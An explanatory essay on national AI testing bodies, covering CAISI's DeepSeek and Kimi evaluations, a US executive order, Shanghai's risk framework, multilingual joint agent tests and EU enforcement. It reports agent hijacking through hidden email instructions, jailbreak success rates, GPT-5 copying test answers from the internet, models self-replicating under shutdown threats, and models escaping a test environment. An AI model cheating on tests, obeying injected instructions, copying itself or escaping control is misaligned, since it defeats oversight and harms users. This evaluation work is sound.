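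In May 2026 the center signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, after renegotiating earlier partnerships to fit its new instructions. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) calls this a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, says the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can measure what a model can do and not just how often it refuses. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

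The center published few of those evaluations. NIST lists a joint test with the UK institute from the Biden years, but the later reports on individual models are about Chinese ones. By the spring of 2026 the center was in effect releasing results for Chinese models but not American ones, although nobody had yet ordered it to stop publishing.

### The DeepSeek evaluation

The best-known public report, from September 2025, concerned the Chinese company DeepSeek. Staff compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Ticong (2025) explains in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that they downloaded the DeepSeek models instead of using the company's own service.

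The table gives some of the scores as percentages of tasks solved. They come from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, a later report that covers the same models. DeepSeek V3.1 was DeepSeek's best model at the time, and gpt-oss is an OpenAI model that anyone can download.

| Benchmark | Subject | DeepSeek V3.1 | gpt-oss | Opus 4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Hacking puzzles | 40.0 | 49.5 | 46.9 | 73.5 |
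| CVE-Bench | Exploiting software flaws | 36.7 | 42.2 | 66.7 | 65.6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 54.8 | 42.6 | 66.7 | 63.0 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 79.3 | 71.2 | 78.8 | 86.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 89.0 | 85.5 | 90.2 | 89.8 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | High school competition mathematics | 77.6 | 72.9 | 66.7 | 91.9 |

Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates". That was fair for hacking, where GPT-5 solved 84% more of the Cybench puzzles than DeepSeek's model, but on general knowledge the gap was about one percentage point. The leading American model also changes from benchmark to benchmark, and DeepSeek V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of the eight benchmarks in the later report.

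The gap was wider in the security tests. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email. An agent asked to summarize an inbox may obey the email and send the user's password to a stranger. In a simulated office, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those built on leading American models. The center also tried a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. With the jailbreak, DeepSeek's model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

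The center also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did, and that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's to reach similar performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies that model as GPT-5 mini.

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, the software developer Hartford calls the report a political hit piece. Hartford objects that outsiders can't check the center's private benchmarks, that it tested no other open models such as Meta's Llama, and that it looked for Chinese bias but not American bias. Hartford makes open models with few restrictions and so has a stake in the argument. The second objection is overstated, because the center tested gpt-oss, which is an open model. There is a good reason to keep benchmarks private, since a model can't have memorized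 an unpublished test. The objection about bias is harder to answer, because the center looked for one country's propaganda, as the Action Plan had told it to.

The center's later work suggests that its staff did not simply look for results that flattered American companies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (May 2026) found that the new Chinese model was cheaper than its closest American counterpart on five of seven benchmarks. The center had also committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick them after seeing the results.

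### Measuring a country's lag

The V4 report also put a number on a question that matters a great deal to officials: how far China is behind. To answer it, the center borrowed a method from school testing called item response theory. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. The center then converts ability into points, where a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 got 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 1,260, so the ratio of their odds is

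10^((1260 − 800) / 400) = 10^1.15 ≈ 14

On a task where V4 has an even chance, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

V4's ability was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 matched American models that were only two months old. The estimated lag therefore depends heavily on who picks the tests. A single measure of ability also obscures differences between tasks. V4 did slightly better than Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks but much worse on a private programming test, scoring 44% against 60%.

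### Models that cheat on tests

In December 2025 the centre published an article on NIST's *CAISI Research Blog* about cheating by AI models. In a Cybench puzzle, a model must break into a deliberately flawed program and find a hidden string of text, called a flag. The scoring program checks only whether the flag is correct. NIST found three cases in which GPT-5 looked up the answer or a walkthrough on the internet, and one case involving OpenAI's o3. It found none in the other models it checked, including models from Anthropic and DeepSeek.

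Cybench has 40 puzzles, so with one attempt at each, three copied answers could add up to 7.5 percentage points to a score. Some models had several attempts, so the real effect was probably smaller. The center's staff now use AI tools to search the records of test runs for such cases.

An alignment researcher might call this reward hacking, like a cleaning robot throwing a rug over a spill, and would want to know how to train a model not to do it. The centre mainly wants an accurate score. If officials restrict models that are good at hacking computers, a score inflated by copied answers could lead them to restrict the wrong one. A tester can prevent the copying by cutting off internet access, but the model would be just as likely to cheat when given another chance.

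The center does employ people who could study the other question. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* names Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, as its head of AI safety. But the center publishes mostly on testing, while the British government funds outside researchers to develop debate. The center's mission seems to explain this better than its staff's interests do.

### Executive Order 14409

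In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group of organizations access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Officials began to reconsider their hands-off approach. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) describes an early plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of models that federal, state and local governments use.

On June 2, Trump signed a narrower order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It requires the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and to set a threshold for calling a model a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models meet the threshold, after consulting other officials.

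A company that is about to finish a new model can ask the government whether the model is above the threshold. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before anyone else gets it. "Trusted partners", such as banks and utilities, would get it next and could use it to find weaknesses in their own systems. The company and the government would choose these partners together. The company may decline to take part, because the order expressly creates no licensing requirement. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump worried that this would stifle innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

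Trump's order doesn't mention the centre and gives the centre's parent body, NIST, only a consulting role. Some officials thought a new group was getting work the centre already did. The order's benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so the order adds nothing on biological or chemical weapons.

The government soon acted without any benchmark. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department's export-control office told Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. Transformer reports that the center seems to have tested the model a few days earlier, but that its findings had little influence on the decision, which the president's advisers fought over.

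*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that White House officials said they had finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline. CBS News found in September that the framework was still unpublished.

### The order to stop publishing

On June 9 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the story and names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. The center could still test models and share the results inside government.

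Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected on June 26 in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser (full text in Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Budd supported the NSA's involvement but asked the White House to let the center publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers build better tests, and that the DeepSeek report had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

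The center continued to publish reports on Chinese models. In July it released one on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and another, with the UK institute, on Moonshot's Kimi K3. NIST also lists a later report on GLM-5.3.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on a Chinese model, also contains some results for American models. On a test of building attacks from 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, GLM-5.2 completed 21% of the possible steps, GPT-5.5 completed 41% and a preview version of Mythos completed 57%. The American companies had switched off some safeguards for these tests. So a month after the order to stop publishing, readers could still learn roughly how good Mythos was at hacking.

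The report on GLM-5.2 has no section on propaganda. In December 2025 the center had found that an earlier Kimi model agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese, but only 7% in English. In an August 2026 letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained that the center had stopped publishing these findings, although under the Action Plan it was supposed to research the subject and publish "as appropriate". The pause cannot be the whole explanation, since the DeepSeek V4 report had already left propaganda out in May. The Trump administration had added propaganda to the center's list of problems, but within a year the center's reports on new models no longer covered it.

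In autumn 2026 the center also published advice on preparing for incidents while training and testing AI. This subject is closer to older safety concerns than most of the center's 2025 list. The advice followed a summer in which AI agents broke into real companies' systems.

### Closer to the White House

The centre had three leaders between April and July 2026. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then took over temporarily, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*.

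In October the news website The Information reported that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Two former officials said staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to a November Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The story's claim that the center had stopped publishing its research is too sweeping, given the reports on Chinese models.

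Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. Congress gives it only $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget, and Transformer reports that a loan adds roughly $5 million this year. Transformer also notes that in their safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, OpenAI and Anthropic credited the UK institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the center with none. The center may have reported its findings privately, but outsiders cannot check.

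A draft bill would authorize $100 million for the centre. Another, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would raise its funding to $20 million and write its duties into law, making it harder for an administration to sideline.

### Should the benchmark be secret?

There is a reasonable case for classifying the NSA's test. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, opposes the secrecy but acknowledges that it stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. A good test may also use unrepaired flaws, and publishing them would help attackers. The center's own work on cheating also supports secrecy, because once the answers are on the internet, a model can look them up or learn them in training, and the test stops measuring skill.

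These arguments apply to the test questions but are weaker for the threshold, the rules for applying it and a summary of the results. Hickok points out that the order requires no unclassified report to Congress and gives its auditors no role. Researchers cannot tell where the threshold is or whether the NSA applies it consistently. Some developers may not learn how their own models scored because their staff lack security clearances.

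The history of the DES cipher supports arguments for both secrecy and openness, since secrecy protected a powerful codebreaking method but held back outside cryptographers. The NSA has also tried openness, when it hosted the center that produced the Orange Book, a public standard for grading computer security. Computer makers wanted a high grade under that standard, but an AI developer might want to stay just below a public threshold to avoid a review.

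As a compromise, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that the Defense Department bring in federally funded research centers as assessors. The federation's main concern is that the NSA's director helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. Candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the security center at Mitre, whose staff worked on the first security kernel. These centers already have secure buildings and cleared experts, and they don't depend on money from AI companies. Government officials would still make the final decision, as they do when outside assessors check cloud computing services for federal use. The federation also wants NIST to publish the qualifications for becoming a trusted partner.

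The extra step would take time, and the review lasts only 30 days. The assessors would be independent of the AI companies but not of the Defense Department, which holds their contracts. They could tell the NSA that its test was badly designed, but the test would stay classified, so university researchers still could not study it or build a better one.

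## State AI bodies in China, Asia and Europe

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US center both dropped "safety" from their names and put more emphasis on security. State bodies in Asia and the rest of Europe have also put more work into measuring AI, but several still study how people could lose control of AI, a risk that isn't on the US center's mission list. Some also test for ordinary mistakes that happen without an attack.

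### Frontier risk tests in Shanghai

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research center, and Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organization, wrote a framework for managing severe AI risks. It places each model in a green, yellow or red zone. Crossing a yellow line is an early warning, and crossing a red line should halt the model's development or release.

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reported the first results, covering seven kinds of risk. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed even the yellow line for cyberattacks or for AI research outside human control. Some reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, reached the yellow zone for deception or for self-replication (copying themselves to other machines).

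*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the report, updated five of the seven areas and tested 13 models, eight Chinese and five American. It found that flaws in just 1% to 5% of the training data could make a model dishonest about unrelated subjects. It also tested whether models would copy themselves under repeated threats of shutdown. Among the remedies tested, extra training cut other AI models' influence on a model's opinions by up to 62%, but reminding agents to act safely gave only superficial protection.

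| Risk | Shanghai AI Laboratory | UK institute | US center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| Biological and chemical misuse | Tested in 2025, not updated in 2026 | On the agenda | On the mission list |
| Loss of control | Three areas: deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research | On the agenda | Not named on the mission list |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Tested, in 2026 on other AI models | Tested on people | Only foreign influence in adversaries' models |
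| Political content | Absent | Absent | Chinese propaganda, until 2026 |

Much of the laboratory's list comes from Western research. Liu and colleagues cite Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and METR when they introduce the idea of frontier risks, and they use the same Cybench hacking puzzles as the US center.

The list omits political content, which matters a great deal to the Chinese government. The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, is responsible for 2023 rules that require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the regulator also keeps its influence through a technical committee that updates a national safety framework every year. Reading only the regulator's rules, or only the laboratory's reports, would give a misleading picture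 of Chinese priorities.

Other Chinese groups have also taken up frontier risks. Researchers at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Chinese Academy of Sciences published their own set of tests, *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). In November 2026 Concordia AI wrote another framework, this time with Z.AI, the company whose GLM models the US center had tested. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) covers models that anyone can download. The involvement of Z.AI staff suggests that interest in frontier risks has spread beyond state laboratories, though it is weak evidence of what the company does before releasing a model.

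### China's association and the international network

On November 21, 2024, bodies from nine countries and the European Commission founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. The network's *Mission statement* (2024) set four priorities: research, joint testing, shared ways to interpret tests, and the inclusion of countries at every level of development.

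China was not a member. The following February, at a summit in Paris, a group of Chinese universities, laboratories and think tanks announced the China AI Safety and Development Association, which they described as China's counterpart to the safety institutes. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) presents it as a way for China to take part in international discussions.

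Unlike the UK institute, the association links existing organizations. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* says it includes leading experts but faces obstacles to gaining influence. Geopolitechs expected a new China-led international organization to replace it as the country's main vehicle for AI safety. The association was still active in July 2026, when it organized a closed-door meeting in Shanghai on frontier AI and critical infrastructure (Institute for AI International Governance, *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"*, 2026). The meeting's subtitle, "Evaluation, Standards and Cooperation", would also have suited a meeting of the network, which China had not joined.

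### The network's new name

In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), with the UK as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The US government may also have influenced it, since it had renamed its own institute six months earlier. NIST said in February 2026 that the US center would use the network to advocate for "U.S. interests" and for good measurement science. But the new name also fit the members' existing work, since their joint tests had always been about methods.

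The network's first guide to good practice, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), came out in July. It covers existing tests that a computer can score. It leaves out red-teaming, tests of AI agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of how much AI helps people do something they otherwise could not. These omissions include much of what safety researchers most want to measure. The guide acknowledges that automatic scoring can lead testers to favor whatever a machine can easily score. Almost all the safety papers in Silva's conference count already relied on automated scores, so the guide may improve common practice without changing its direction. After meeting in Seoul in July, members planned to give particular attention to agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

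### A joint test in nine languages

The network had already tested agents in its third joint exercise, in 2025. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands, one led by Singapore on fraud and leaks of private information, and one led by the UK on hacking. Every member except the US took part, although the hacking strand used the US center's version of Cybench.

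In the Singapore strand, two AI models worked as agents on 156 tasks in English and in eight other languages, including Japanese, Kiswahili and Telugu. In some tasks, the user asked for something criminal, such as finding a fake passport. In others, an attacker had hidden instructions in a file. A third group involved no attacker; for example, an agent had to post tweets from a file, one of which contained a password.

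Two other models and people working for the institutes judged whether the agent had behaved safely. The human judges passed the larger agent on 46% of tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% across languages, and the smaller one on 23%. The larger agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or being unable to use the tools, so its pass rate doesn't mean that it did harm in more than half of the tasks.

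The differences between languages are hard to interpret because the test was small. With 156 tasks, chance alone could move a 46% pass rate by about 8 percentage points in either direction:

1.96 × √(0.46 × 0.54 / 156) ≈ 0.08

English did slightly better overall, but only for one of the two agents.

Depending on the language, one judge model contradicted the human verdict in 15% to 36% of cases, and the other in 23% to 41%. The judge models were usually more lenient than people. For example, they treated a user's request that an agent move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. In other cases, an agent started a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. People failed the agent because it had partly complied, while some judge models passed it because it had not finished.

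Human annotators also disagreed with one another about whether unblocking a website is always unsafe, and whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymizing it. Some marked every case as a pass or fail, while others more readily marked difficult cases as impossible to assess. The judge models' error rates therefore partly reflect how unclear the questions were.

In the hacking strand, testers from the UK, the EU and Australia changed one setting at a time, much as Sandia's engineers had varied the features of a simulated building. The choice of benchmark affected the results most. Rewording the agent's instructions had no significant effect, and ten attempts at each task gave hardly more certainty than five.

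### Who ran the models

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) examines the roles of all ten members in the three published joint exercises. In each one, the institutes in charge also ran the models and built the tools for analyzing the results. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the agent test, but Singapore ran them and provided the scoring method. The judge models were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

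National wealth can't fully explain the division of labor, because there is no record of Canada running a model in these exercises either. The published documents don't show whether the two countries chose their roles. Still, an institute that supplies tasks has less influence than one that decides what counts as a safe answer.

### Languages, leaks and the Singapore Consensus

Singapore's institute has used its leading role to work on problems that Western companies might easily overlook. According to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), it also ran the second joint exercise, which covered ten languages, and each institute checked the answers in its own language. Japan's institute has a smaller documented role. In the agent test, it assessed the Japanese answers and helped check Singapore's verdicts on the English ones.

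In June 2026 the Singaporean and Korean institutes followed up with a test of how agents leak data in routine use. According to Singapore AISI (2026), the earlier exercise had shown agents struggling with sensitive data even when nobody was trying to trick them. For example, an agent may not understand who will see a message. These failures resemble the cleaning robot's accidents in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* more than the agent hijackings studied by the US center.

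In April 2025, Singapore also hosted discussions among more than 100 participants from 11 countries, which led to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). The document sorts research into three broad areas without ranking them: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. It draws on existing agendas from the UK institute, NIST, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, among others, so it is better evidence of what the field already agreed on than of a new direction from government.

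The next version, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), does set some priorities: growing misuse, the safety of models that anyone can download, and AI that resists oversight. It also adds a fourth area, preparing society for failures that are not prevented. The contributors include staff of the Shanghai laboratory, the EU's AI Office, and the British, Japanese and Korean institutes, but none from the US center. Bengio and colleagues note that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, so companies also need stronger incentives to use them.

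### Legal demand for evaluation in the European Union

The EU's AI Act gives companies an incentive to develop methods they can defend to a regulator, even if their customers never ask about them. Companies with the most advanced general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A code of practice, which they can sign to help show that they comply, lists four such risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The code also requires evaluations that others can reproduce and whose results hold outside the test.

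The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is six operations for each of the model's adjustable numbers, multiplied by the number of word fragments in the training data. For a model with 100 billion adjustable numbers and 20 trillion fragments, that gives

6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵

This measure is easy to calculate but only roughly indicates what a model can do. Those who drafted the code's safety chapter expected the duties to cover only about 5 to 15 companies, and doubted that the threshold would stay suitable for long.

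In October 2025 the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, released six outside studies on how to classify and assess AI models (European Commission, 2025). One of them, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, proposes combining tests of a model's abilities with safety benchmarks. Staff of the center and the AI Office, which enforces the EU AI Act's rules for these models, then helped write a paper in *Science* on how to get useful evidence about risk without overburdening companies. The Joint Research Centre's *New paper in Science* (2026) presents this as a practical problem under the Act, because requiring companies to test their models doesn't settle how much testing is enough.

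Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. Its evaluation unit had 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Three weeks later the office sent its first formal requests for information. Companies whose models pose systemic risk got extra questions, and the office has appointed a lead scientific adviser on testing, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

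Legal powers don't guarantee early warning. In July, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. A leading member of the European Parliament complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post, according to Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

### Mission, law or politics

These bodies now share an interest in measurement, but not the narrower American focus on security. Because of its legal powers, the EU urgently needs evaluation methods that can withstand a challenge. Those powers don't explain its choice of four risks, since the UK institute studies much the same ones without comparable powers.

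Politics affects who cooperates and what they publish more than it affects the research agenda. It helps explain why China built a separate association and why the US center looked for Chinese propaganda. But the Shanghai laboratory's list of research problems does not differ sharply from the British one, which suggests that political rivalry does not decide the agenda.

A body's mission explains more of the differences. The same Chinese government has a research laboratory that studies deceptive AI and a regulator that polices political content. Singapore's institute works closely with the agency that develops and regulates the country's digital industries, so it is unsurprising that the institute tests whether agents can handle everyday tasks in several languages. Politicians can still change a mission, as they did when they removed individual rights from the US center's list.
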